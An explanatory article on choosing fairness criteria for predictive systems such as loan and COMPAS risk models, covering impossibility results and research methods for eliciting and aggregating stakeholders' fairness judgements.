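# Whose values count in AI fairness decisions: asking stakeholders and choosing who is asked

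## Why must someone choose a fairness criterion, and who is usually asked?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different people and groups, and how to make that treatment fair. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use systems that learn from past records to predict, for example, whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a defendant will reoffend. A system's decision subjects are the people it makes or informs decisions about. A fairness criterion is a rule stating what must be equal or alike in how the system treats people or groups. Researchers have proposed more than fifty measures of fairness (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*), and many of them are incompatible. Whoever builds or buys a system has to choose among them, knowingly or by default. Some researchers and organisations now make the choice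 by asking people what they consider fair.

### Three criteria and one lender

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether each applicant will repay, and approves those with a positive prediction. The applicants belong to two groups, A and B, such as men and women or two ethnic groups.

Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which is based on the model's errors. It requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in each group. The true positive rate is the percentage of people who would repay that the model approves, and the false positive rate is the percentage of people who would default that it approves. Predictive parity requires approvals to be correct equally often in each group, so if 80% of approved applicants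 in group A repay, 80% of those in group B must too.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay, and the model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would default | 50 | 80 |
| Repayers approved | 40 | 16 |
| Defaulters approved | 10 | 16 |
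| All approvals | 50 | 32 |
| Share of approvals that are correct | 80% | 50% |

Equalized odds holds exactly, and the other two criteria fail. The model has the same error rates in both groups, but a larger share of group B would default, so approvals in that group are less reliable.

The lender can restore predictive parity by tightening the rule for group B until only 4 of the 80 defaulters are approved, so that 16 of 20 approvals are correct. But the false positive rate in group B then falls to 5%, against 20% in group A, and the gap in approvals widens to 50 in group A against 20 in group B. If the lender instead approves 18 more people from group B to reach demographic parity, at least 14 of them will be defaulters, because only four unapproved repayers remain. That breaks equalized odds and makes approvals in group B even less reliable.

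No cleverer model would escape the problem. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that ties the quantities together. Write p for the share of a group that would repay and v for the share of approvals that are correct:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × true positive rate

If p differs between the groups but v and the true positive rate are the same, the false positive rates must differ. The one useful exception is a model that never approves a defaulter, because v is then 1 and both false positive rates are zero.

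Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. The first is that scores match actual rates within each group, so that about 70% of the people scored at 70% turn out positive. The second is that people who turn out positive have the same average score in each group, and the third is the same requirement for people who turn out negative. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rate of positive outcomes. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The proof also applies when a person, such as a loan officer, assigns the scores.

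Both papers addressed a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. Here the positive prediction is the harmful one. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that the high-risk label was correct about equally often for both groups. In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given those rates, a tool whose high-risk label was correct equally often for both groups had to show some inequality of the kind ProPublica found.

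### Why accuracy does not settle it

People can't always avoid choosing a fairness criterion by picking the most accurate model, because equally accurate models can spread their mistakes differently. Each row below describes a possible model for the same 200 applicants, and each model judges 160 of them correctly.

| Criterion met | Group A: approved (of whom repay) | Group B: approved (of whom repay) |
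|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 50 (40) | 32 (16) |
| Predictive parity | 35 (28) | 15 (12) |
| Demographic parity | 40 (36) | 40 (19) |

Where accuracy does differ, it still treats refusing someone who would have repaid as equally bad as approving someone who defaults, and few lenders or applicants would agree. In criminal justice, Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. Deciding how much weight to give each error is already a value judgement.

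Someone must also decide how much accuracy to give up for equality. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) showed survey participants three imaginary skin cancer models. The first was 94% accurate overall, with 89% for women and 99% for men. The second was 91% accurate overall, with 90% for women and 92% for men. The third was 86% accurate for both groups, which made it equal but less accurate for women than the most unequal model. Participants gave accuracy more weight for cancer than for flu.

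Hardt and colleagues argued against demographic parity partly on grounds of accuracy. It would forbid a perfect predictor from approving 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, even if those were exactly the people who would repay. They add that a lender can satisfy demographic parity while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. This second objection is hard to answer, but the first depends on taking the recorded outcome as the right standard. If group B repays less often because past discrimination left its members poorer, someone can reasonably hold that a perfect forecast perpetuates the injustice. Better prediction does not resolve that disagreement, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend a way of handling such conflicts. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

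### From prescribing to asking

Early researchers mostly prescribed fairness criteria. In a typical example, Hardt and colleagues defined a criterion, argued for it, and showed how to adjust a model to meet it. Definitions multiplied so fast that Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" and set about cataloguing them. Meanwhile, the impossibility proofs had shown that another definition would not settle the disagreement over which to use. Several groups of researchers began asking the public instead of prescribing a criterion themselves.

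In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) wrote that earlier studies had prescribed how fair decisions ought to be made, whereas they would describe how people actually judge fairness. They asked 576 people whether a bail decision could fairly use each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects. Among the crowd workers on the panel, 95% accepted the use of current charges and 71% rejected the use of education and school behaviour. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. Participants generally preferred dividing the money in proportion to those rates over dividing it equally.

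Srivastava and colleagues came closest to the lender's problem. They showed participants two models' predictions for ten imaginary people, together with the true outcomes, and asked which model was more discriminatory. Each participant answered up to 20 such questions, and the researchers inferred which fairness criterion best fitted their answers. It was demographic parity for 80% of the 100 participants who judged crime prediction and 73% of the 100 who judged cancer prediction. Hardt and colleagues had called this criterion seriously flawed, and Chouldechova had set it aside as difficult to motivate for predicting reoffending. Because the participants' answers conflicted with the experts' arguments, it matters a good deal whose judgement counts.

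Srivastava and colleagues call their approach descriptive, but they also argue that the most appropriate criterion is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that such work implicitly assumes people are good judges of what is fair. A survey can establish what its respondents think, but showing what a lender should do requires a further argument.

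Asking stakeholders has not replaced prescribing a fairness criterion. Verheyden and colleagues report that data scientists still typically select the metric. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review of 45 software engineering papers, found 19 that define fairness as a formal, mathematical property of the software.

### The usual panels

Elicitation is any structured way of collecting people's judgements so that others can use them. The people who answer are the panel, which stands for a larger target population, such as all adults in a country or everyone who applies to the lender.

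Many panels consist of crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Recruiting them is fast and cheap. Saxena and colleagues recruited 1,800 over two days in April 2018 at 20 cents each, or $360 in total. Srivastava and colleagues paid $5 for a much longer task. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers often give answers as good as or better than those of commercial survey panels. Platforms can also filter workers by occupation or situation. Verheyden and colleagues used Prolific to find 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers to test a tool for assessing fairness in job matching.

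Developers, the people who build AI systems, are often asked by default because they are already involved. Students are similarly easy for university researchers to reach, and volunteers need no payment. The Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website about how self-driving cars should act in moral dilemmas, collected views from whoever chose to visit.

Decision subjects, such as people refused a loan or jailed by a judge, are harder to reach because there is no convenient list of them. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied 56 publications, interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, and found that projects widely used stand-ins for the people affected. One educational software project asked teachers to think as if they were the children.

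Panels of this sort are convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to reach, and nobody knows what chance each member of the target population had of being selected. In a probability sample, organisers draw people at random so that each member has a known, nonzero chance of selection. A statistician can then estimate how far the panel's answer is likely to be from the population's. A larger convenience sample does not provide the same assurance, because a thousand more volunteers may lean the same way as the first thousand.

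Organisers can partly correct for an unrepresentative panel by weighting, or counting some respondents more than others so that the panel matches the target population on chosen traits. In Srivastava and colleagues' study, 74% of participants were liberal, against 33% of the US public, so weighting would count each conservative answer more heavily. Organisers still would not know whether conservatives who do paid tasks online think like those who do not. Recruiting a panel to match the population has the same limit. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues added 380 respondents from a survey firm who came within five percentage points of US figures on gender, education and political leaning, but matching on those traits does not make a panel a random sample. Sortition combines chance with matching by choosing a panel by lottery, usually with quotas for traits such as age and education.

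### Four choices in every exercise

Delgado and colleagues sort participation exercises by why they happen, what is open to discussion, who takes part, in what form, and how the parties share power. For a fairness criterion, this means deciding what to ask, whom to ask, how to combine the answers, and how much authority to give the result.

The wording and scope of the question limit what a panel can express. Srivastava and colleagues paired only models of equal accuracy, a sensible control that also kept participants in the main experiment from trading accuracy for equality. Outside the laboratory, the limits can be political. Public officials told Delgado and colleagues that legislation already required an AI risk assessment tool, so participants could discuss how to use it but not whether to. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) raise a related worry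 about systems that assign pupils to schools. They argue that satisfying individual preferences for a limited number of places may hold back progress towards a just distribution.

Any stakeholder could be asked, meaning anyone with an interest in the system. For a loan model, that includes applicants, loan officers, the bank and the wider public. In the projects that Delgado and colleagues studied, the people running the exercise nearly always decided who counted as a stakeholder.

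Combining the answers requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many individual judgements into one collective choice. The choice of rule matters because participants disagree. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), a crowdsourcing study of a job-matching system, sorted participants into five clusters by the measures they preferred. Two clusters showed no particular preference for fairness measures, and the other three favoured different ones. A majority vote could let the largest cluster decide, while an average could produce a compromise that no cluster wanted. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, offers many rules but has also proved that none of them satisfies every reasonable requirement. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites Seth Baum's argument that picking a rule is therefore a moral choice by the designer. *Moral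 Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) found few papers on participatory machine learning that deal with stakeholders whose values truly conflict.

The authority given to public input can range from advice to a binding rule. Saxena and colleagues offer public attitudes as one input to a conversation between technologists and ethicists. Draxler, Mehr and Kern go further and use input from the general public to guide the design of a machine-learning system. Robertson and Salehi doubt that aggregated preferences are enough for democratic governance. Their concern is legitimacy, which gives people subject to a decision reason to accept it as rightly made, even if they disagree with it. Srivastava and colleagues called their own panel study an initial step and noted that participants, who had no personal stake in the outcome, might have answered differently if the models had been used to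 judge them.

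## How are people's judgements turned into a fairness criterion?

Few loan applicants could say whether they favour equalized odds or predictive parity. Researchers therefore ask easier questions, such as which of two models discriminates more, and infer a criterion from the answers. To do this, they need a theory of how people answer and must decide in advance what kinds of criterion a person could hold.

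### Matching a person to a ready-made criterion

Srivastava and colleagues allowed for four criteria: demographic parity, predictive parity, equal false negative rates (one half of equalized odds) and equal overall error rates. Their procedure assumes that each participant follows one of these throughout, and finds the one that best fits their answers.

It starts with a response model, a formula for how someone who holds a given criterion would answer. For each criterion, the researchers computed the relevant rate in each group. For demographic parity, this is the share of the group with a positive prediction. They then measured how unequal the rates were:

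I = 1/(2N) × the sum over groups of [(b/μ)² − 1]

Here b is a group's rate, μ is the average of the N groups' rates, and I is zero when all the rates are equal. Someone who follows criterion h names model 1 as the more discriminatory with probability

P(model 1 | h) = exp(I₁) / (exp(I₁) + exp(I₂))

where I₁ and I₂ are the two models' inequality by the standard of h. People usually name the model that is more unequal by their own standard, but they can slip, and the formula leaves a lot of room for slips. With four groups, I cannot exceed 1.5. Even if one model is as unequal as possible and the other is perfectly equal, the chance of the expected answer is only 82%.

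The second step is a Bayesian update. Each criterion starts with a probability of 25%, and after each answer o the computer revises it:

P(h | o) = P(o | h) × P(h) / P(o)

Suppose a follower of demographic parity would name model 1 with probability 0.8, while followers of the other three criteria would be equally likely to name either model. If the participant names model 1, the probability that they follow demographic parity rises from 25% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5), or about 35%. Six such answers in a row would raise it to 85%.

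The third step is choosing the next question. Many of the 9,262 possible questions barely separate the criteria, so the computer picks the one expected to concentrate the probability most on a single criterion, as measured by the expected sum of the squared probabilities. In simulations, this method took about 20 answers to identify a criterion with confidence, while random questions took at least 600. The researchers set the limit at 20 questions for this reason, and because the questions were slow to answer and quickly became repetitive.

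They counted a participant as matched when one criterion's probability passed 80%. The full results were as follows.

| Best-fitting criterion | Crime prediction | Cancer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal error rates | 0% | 3% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No confident match | 14% | 24% |

The researchers had instead registered the prediction that most people would want equal false positive or false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. To check whether participants had favoured demographic parity only because it was the easiest to see, they ran a smaller version of the study that calculated and displayed every disparity. Demographic parity still matched the judgements of 17 of 20 participants for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer.

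The result also depends on the list of criteria. In another version, the researchers removed demographic parity and added two criteria, one of them equal false positive rates. About half of the 50 participants in each scenario then matched none of the criteria. This supports demographic parity, as the researchers concluded, but 32% of the participants in the crime scenario now counted as confident followers of equal false positive rates, which had not been on the original list. The procedure finds the best fit among the criteria it is given, and these may not include a person's real view.

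Later work suggests that a single existing measure often doesn't capture what people consider fair. In *I think this is fair* (2025), people without technical training chose different fairness measures for different personal characteristics. Some wanted a system to meet two measures at once or to combine parts of several. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) criticises the field in general for confining people to existing measures, whether researchers infer a preference from judgements about individual predictions, infer it from choices between models, or explain the measures and ask directly.

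The choice of respondents affects the final count. The Bayesian update handles one person at a time and would work equally well on judges, defendants or statisticians. The 80% figure describes 100 Mechanical Turk workers, who leaned heavily liberal, and it depends on their having understood the displays as the researchers intended.

### Searching for a person's own trade-off

Metric elicitation replaces the list of criteria with a formula whose weights vary from person to person. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced the idea for models without groups. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, added fairness. For a lender with two groups of applicants, their formula is

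cost = (1 − λ) × (a₁ × FNR + a₂ × FPR) + λ × (b₁ × FNR gap + b₂ × FPR gap)

FNR is the false negative rate, the share of repayers whom the model refuses, and FPR is the false positive rate. Each gap is the absolute difference between the groups' rates. The a weights represent how bad each kind of error is, the b weights represent which gap matters more, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of equality relative to accuracy. A person who cared only about equalized odds would have λ = 1 and positive values for both b weights.

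The respondent repeatedly chooses between two models, and the procedure recovers the weights in three stages. It first offers pairs of models that treat both groups identically, so the gaps are zero and the answers depend only on the a weights. Next, it gives everyone in one group the same prediction and varies the other group's error rates. This fixes which group has the higher rate, so the absolute values no longer complicate the calculation and the procedure can solve for the b weights. Finally, it searches for λ.

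In a simplified example of the search, suppose the errors combine into one error rate and the gaps into one gap, both in percentage points, so that the cost is (1 − λ) × error + λ × gap. For each candidate value of λ, the computer finds the model with the lowest cost. The last column, which the computer has no access to, shows how bad each model is in the view of the respondent, whose true λ is 0.3.

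| Candidate λ | Error | Gap | Cost to the respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 25 | 18.00 |
| 0.125 | 15.5 | 17 | 15.95 |
| 0.1875 | 16.0 | 14 | 15.40 |
| 0.25 | 16.5 | 12 | 15.15 |
| 0.3125 | 17.3 | 10 | 15.11 |
| 0.375 | 18.3 | 8 | 15.21 |
| 0.5 | 21.3 | 4 | 16.11 |
| 0.75 | 27.3 | 1 | 19.41 |
| 1 | 32.3 | 0 | 22.61 |

The cost falls as the candidate approaches the true value and rises after passing it. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that their full version also has a single best point, which is why a binary search works. In each round, the respondent considers five evenly spaced candidates and answers four questions, each comparing the models at two neighbouring candidates.

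1. The candidates are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The respondent prefers the model for 0.25 to its neighbours at 0 and 0.5, so the true value lies between 0 and 0.5.
2. The candidates are 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. The model for 0.25 wins again, which leaves the range from 0.125 to 0.375.
3. The candidates are 0.125, 0.1875, 0.25, 0.3125 and 0.375. The model for 0.3125 beats its neighbours, which leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.375.

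After 12 answers, the estimate is the midpoint, 0.3125. This implies that the respondent would accept about 0.45 points of extra error to close the gap by one point. The true figure is 0.43.

The third round also shows what fine comparisons people must make. The respondent had to prefer a model with 17.3% error and a gap of 10 points to one with 16.5% error and a gap of 12. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the estimates stay close to the true weights if people answer wrongly only when the two models are nearly tied by their own formula. The proof does not cover someone who misreads a chart or gets tired.

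One concern is that people could tire of answering so many questions. At the precision used in the paper's simulations, its formula gives about 550 questions for two groups and two outcomes, and nearly 68,000 for five of each. The simulated respondents answered every question, and the procedure recovered their weights closely, but the paper included no human respondents.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, ran what they describe as the first test of metric elicitation with people. The test had ten participants, and the formula it estimated had no fairness term. Participants compared cancer-screening models by the number of patients each would classify correctly and incorrectly. The researchers used a binary search over these choices to estimate how much worse each participant considered a missed cancer than a false alarm. For nine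 of the ten, the resulting formula predicted at least 87% of their answers to 15 further questions. This is encouraging, although the researchers had no simpler method to compare it with. None of the ten could confidently put a number on the trade-off when asked directly, which is a good argument for inferring it from their choices.

The estimates also varied widely. One participant's weights made a missed cancer 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, and two others' made it 31 times as bad. All ten participants were aged 25 to 28 and had degrees. If such similar people disagree this much, who is asked could easily matter more than how precise the search is.

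The formula contains only error rates and the gaps between them, so it can represent equalized odds but not demographic parity, which compares approval rates. If most people favor demographic parity, as Srivastava and colleagues' participants did, the search would still return a precise set of weights, but those weights would not represent their view.

Hiranandani and colleagues say that their work leaves open who the respondents should be. They call the respondent an oracle, which may be one expert, a group of experts or a whole population of users. For an internet service, they suggest running two models and treating the one that attracts more engagement as the population's choice, but people whom a system has turned away would have little chance to engage with it. A group may also have no single formula to find. If applicants have a λ of 0.6 and shareholders have a λ of 0.1, the procedure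 can recover either value to any desired precision, but the lender still has to decide whose value to use.

### Constraining the model pair by pair

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2021), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, do not look for a general formula. They argue that people often cannot put their idea of fairness into words but can recognise fairness or unfairness in a particular case. Their panel members therefore see the records of two people, A and B, and choose one of four answers:

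- the model must treat A and B alike
- A must do at least as well as B
- B must do at least as well as A
- the model may treat them differently in any way

Panel members judge only how applicant A should fare compared with applicant B, not whether A should get a loan. The learning algorithm still determines who gets one, and it optimizes for accuracy.

Write h(A) for the probability that the model approves A. If a panel member says that B must do at least as well as A, then h(A) − h(B) should be zero or less. An answer of "alike" adds the same demand in the other direction. A model that met every panel member's demands exactly might be useless, so the researchers built in two kinds of leeway. The algorithm solves this problem:

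minimise the model's error rate, subject to

1. h(A) − h(B) ≤ γ + α for every pair
2. the average of w × α over all the pairs shown ≤ η

The first allowance, γ, is a difference that the model may leave between any two people without penalty. Anything beyond it is an excess, α, which can differ from pair to pair. The computer multiplies each excess by w, the share of the panel that made the demand. The average of these products must stay within a budget, η.

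Suppose the model approves Amir with probability 80% and Beth with probability 50%, and six of ten panel members said that Beth must do at least as well as Amir. If γ is 0.1, the difference of 0.3 exceeds it by 0.2, and weighting this excess by 0.6 gives 0.12. If the panel judged four pairs and the other three have no excess, the average is 0.03. A budget of 0.05 would allow the difference, but a budget of 0.02 would force the algorithm to narrow it from 30 points to about 23, even if the model became less accurate.

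The algorithm simulates a game between two players. One chooses a model, and the other raises the penalty on whichever demands that model violates. Over many rounds, their average play approaches the best solution. Jung and colleagues proved that the result has nearly the lowest error possible under the panel's demands and violates them by little more than the allowances. With enough data, the same holds for new people from the same population. The proof assumes a method that solves ordinary classification problems perfectly, but in practice they used an approximate one.

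They tried the procedure on 43 undergraduates. Each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and said whether the model should treat the two equally. The records included race, age and criminal history but not whether the person had reoffended. The researchers then trained separate models for each student, varying γ while keeping η at zero.

Meeting some students' fairness demands reduced accuracy far more than meeting others'. Without any fairness demands, the best model was wrong 32% of the time. Under the most demanding sets of answers, the error rose to 50%, no better than random guessing. The algorithm could remove most of the unfairness with little loss of accuracy for some students, but for others it could do no better than mix random guesses into its predictions. Error was generally higher for students who made more demands, with a correlation of about 0.69, but it still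 varied by nearly eight percentage points among students who made about 16 demands.

Jung and colleagues also pooled all 1,432 demands. The algorithm could match an unconstrained model's accuracy while violating the average demand by about 25%. The researchers concluded that roughly a quarter of the demands caused all the difficulty.

The pooled version aggregates the panel's judgements by multiplying each violation by the share of members who made the demand. Violating a demand from one member in ten therefore uses up a tenth as much of the budget as violating a unanimous one. If only one member has ever been a defendant and notices an unfairness that the others overlook, the algorithm can disregard that objection while using little of the budget.

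Jung and colleagues warned against using their results to change COMPAS because the students on their panel had no stake in it, and they suggested that a real application might ask prison inmates. They also expected the objection that a biased panel would produce a biased model. They replied that fairness and bias are subjective in this setting, and that anyone who wants an objective standard of neutrality should pursue it through the choice of whom to ask and how. This position is consistent, but it means the procedure cannot correct for a badly chosen panel.

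### Learning who counts as similar

Jung and colleagues' approach is a variant of individual fairness, the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. The usual version requires a measure of how similar any two people are, and such a measure is hard to write down. Several groups have tried to learn one from human judgements.

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, recruited people through Prolific who said they had served on a US jury. The 20 who passed the quality checks each rated how likely 200 defendants were to reoffend, on a five-point scale. The researchers treated defendants with similar ratings as similar, then used three existing methods to learn how much each recorded trait should count towards the distance between defendants. They compared the learned measures with a simple distance that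 uses the traits as recorded, testing both on defendants not used in the learning. The learned measures were only slightly better at predicting ratings but clearly better at identifying which of two defendants was more like a third.

The weak point is the step from risk ratings to a fairness criterion. Participants estimated risk and earned a ten-cent bonus for each bail decision that fitted what the defendant later did, so they were rewarded for good prediction. Two defendants may seem equally likely to reoffend without deserving the same treatment, for instance if one looks risky mainly because police patrol their neighbourhood more heavily. Participants also disagreed about how risk should affect bail. Among defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, one participant would have granted bail to 76.5% and another to none.

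More recent studies ask about similarity or fairness more directly. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) uses questions of the form "is this person more similar to the second or the third?" It assumes that people choose the closer person more often as the difference between the two distances grows, and proves that its algorithm can then recover the distance measure.

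*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) uses crowd workers' judgements to test measures of how similar two defendants are. Workers see two defendants whom a measure rates as very similar but who have very different risk scores. If the measure is good, workers should find the difference unfair. If they often find it acceptable, the measure probably leaves out something they consider relevant or includes something they consider irrelevant. By comparing measures with and without race, the researchers can let the crowd decide whether race should be included.

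In *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), a standard described as a community's own may come from people outside that community. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants, and a majority vote decided which pairs were similar, with ties counting as dissimilar. In the next phase, annotators were told that each pair met "the community's similarity standard". The community in this design is the group of defendants being judged, but the paper treats the make-up of the panel as a separate choice.

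### Learning a mixture of criteria from ratings

Researchers can estimate how much weight people give to several fairness criteria, instead of matching each person to one. In *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025) did this for a tool that US transplant surgeons use when offered a kidney. The tool, from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), predicts how long a patient would wait for another good offer and how likely the patient is to die before then.

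The researchers recruited 85 people through Prolific and kept 83. Each person saw ten donors, with ten possible recipients for each. They saw every recipient's age, race and gender, the tool's two predictions, and whether the surgeon had gone ahead with the transplant. They then rated the tool's fairness from 1 to 7 for each of three comparisons: older with younger patients, women with men, and Black patients with others.

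The tool predicts quantities instead of giving a yes or no, so the researchers adapted the standard criteria. In their versions, demographic parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. Equalized odds requires this among patients for whom the surgeon made the same decision. Predictive parity requires surgeons to have made the same decisions across groups for patients with the same predictions. For each criterion, the researchers calculated a score φ that is zero when the groups match and grows as they diverge.

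They assumed that people rescale the three scores to a common range and combine them:

perceived unfairness = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + β₃φ₃

The weights β are positive and add up to 1. A person converts the total into a rating, with some random error. The algorithm starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted and real ratings. It produces one set of weights for the whole panel.

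| Comparison | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 7 (completely fair) |
| Race | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 7 (completely fair) |
| Age | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 1 (completely unfair) |

Telukunta and colleagues see a strong preference for the two criteria that take the surgeon's decision into account. The difference is large for race, but for gender the three weights are not far from a third each, and the researchers give no margins of error. The ratings in the last column are outputs of the fitted model, not averages of people's answers.

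As written, the paper's rescaling formula sets the largest of the three scores to one end of the range and the smallest to the other, whatever their actual size. The model could therefore receive the same scores for a tool with tiny disparities as for one with huge disparities. Two of the three criteria use the surgeon's decision as their standard, so they cannot detect unfairness that the surgeons and the tool share.

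The researchers also tested the algorithm on simulated panels. When every simulated person cared only about demographic parity, the algorithm recovered a weight of about 0.95 for that criterion. When the panel split evenly among the three criteria, the criterion with the highest weight changed from run to run. No single set of weights fitted such a panel clearly better than the others, so the result depended partly on the random starting point. Someone who saw only one run could mistake its result for the panel's view.

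The real panel was younger and better educated than the US population, and 3.4% of its members were Hispanic, compared with 18% of the public. The researchers plan to survey transplant surgeons and other groups separately. They did not see the panel's judgement on age as a reason to change the tool. They argue that the difference between age groups is clinically justified because age strongly predicts survival, and they advised UNOS to explain it better to the public.

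## Do the answers show what people value?

Asking people what they value is useful only if they understand the question and would give much the same answer to another reasonable version of it. Otherwise, even a perfectly representative panel's answers reflect the questionnaire rather than what people value.

### Do people understand the criteria?

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could understand a fairness criterion after reading a plain explanation of it. Each criterion was presented as a rule that a decision-maker, such as a hiring manager, had to follow. Under demographic parity, for example, women's share of the job offers had to equal their share of the applicants. Participants then answered nine questions about what the rule allowed. One question was whether the rule always let the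 manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It does not, because if women are half the applicants but two-thirds of the most qualified, some offers may have to go to less qualified men.

In the first of two studies, 147 people recruited through a survey firm answered questions about demographic parity and got an average of 6.2 out of 9 right. In the second, 349 people each saw one of four rules: demographic parity, equalized odds, equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates. The researchers dropped some questions that were poor measures of understanding, leaving four to eight for each rule. The average score was 53%, which is not much better than guessing, because most of the original questions had only two possible answers.

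People with a degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school. The hardest rule was equal false negative rates, with scores 11 points below those for demographic parity. This rule concerns qualified applicants who receive no offer, and several participants could not see why a manager would turn down a qualified person.

People who said they knew how to apply the rule scored higher on comprehension in the first study but not in the second, so confidence was an unreliable guide to understanding. People who understood a rule better also tended to like it less. In the first study, those who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 out of 9, and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. The link was much weaker in the second study, with a correlation of about 0.1. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a criterion may also see what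 it sacrifices. If so, a survey that counts approval without checking comprehension will overstate support.

A person can also use a fairness tool successfully without understanding it. The tool that Verheyden and colleagues tested in 2026 rates a job-matching system on four fairness measures and combines them into one score, using weights that the user sets. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the group that fared worst on a trait of their choice. Yet the participants' median score on a test of how the tool and its measures worked was only 40% beforehand and 43% afterwards. Test scores did not predict who would find the right group, but time spent on the tasks did. The researchers think this is because the tool shows at a glance which groups score worst, so people can point to one without knowing what the scores mean.

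Participants express their values by setting the weights, which requires them to know what they are weighing. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. In both groups, how well people thought they understood the tool depended more on whether they were already familiar with fairness measures than on their test results.

### Different menus, different favourites

Srivastava and colleagues found that demographic parity best fitted most of their participants' answers, but other definitions have done best in other questionnaires. Participants in the study by Saxena and colleagues generally favoured splitting $50,000 between two loan applicants in proportion to their repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, that split gives the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200. The only alternatives offered were an equal split and giving everything to the applicant with the higher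 rate. The researchers acknowledge that they tested outcomes, not the definitions behind them. One definition they studied, never favouring a worse applicant over a better one, allows all three splits, so someone who believed in it could have chosen any of them.

In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues asked 502 Mechanical Turk workers to compare two flawed models for granting bail. According to a summary by Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), a slim majority preferred equal false positive rates, while a substantial minority preferred equal accuracy or demographic parity. In Kandul and colleagues' own experiment, students chose among four criteria.

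| Study | Panel | Task | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | 2,000 crowd workers | Rate three ways to split a loan | Split in proportion to repayment rates |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 100 crowd workers per scenario | Say which of two models discriminates more | Demographic parity |
| Harrison and colleagues | 502 crowd workers | Compare two flawed bail models | Equal false positive rates, narrowly |
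| *I think this is fair* | 26 potential loan applicants | Choose from eight criteria for each trait, or describe another | Same decision if only that trait changed |
| Kandul and colleagues | 54 students without guidance | Choose one of four criteria | Equal accuracy |

These studies differ in subject and participants as well as in their questions, so the table cannot show how much the questions alone matter. The closest comparison is between Srivastava and colleagues' crime scenario and Harrison and colleagues' bail scenario. Both recruited participants through Mechanical Turk and asked them to judge predictions about defendants, but the two panels favoured different criteria. The criterion Harrison and colleagues' panel favoured was not an option in the main version of Srivastava and colleagues' study. A claim that the public prefers a criterion therefore means little without a list of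 the alternatives. An organisation that wanted a particular answer could probably find a respectable questionnaire that would produce it.

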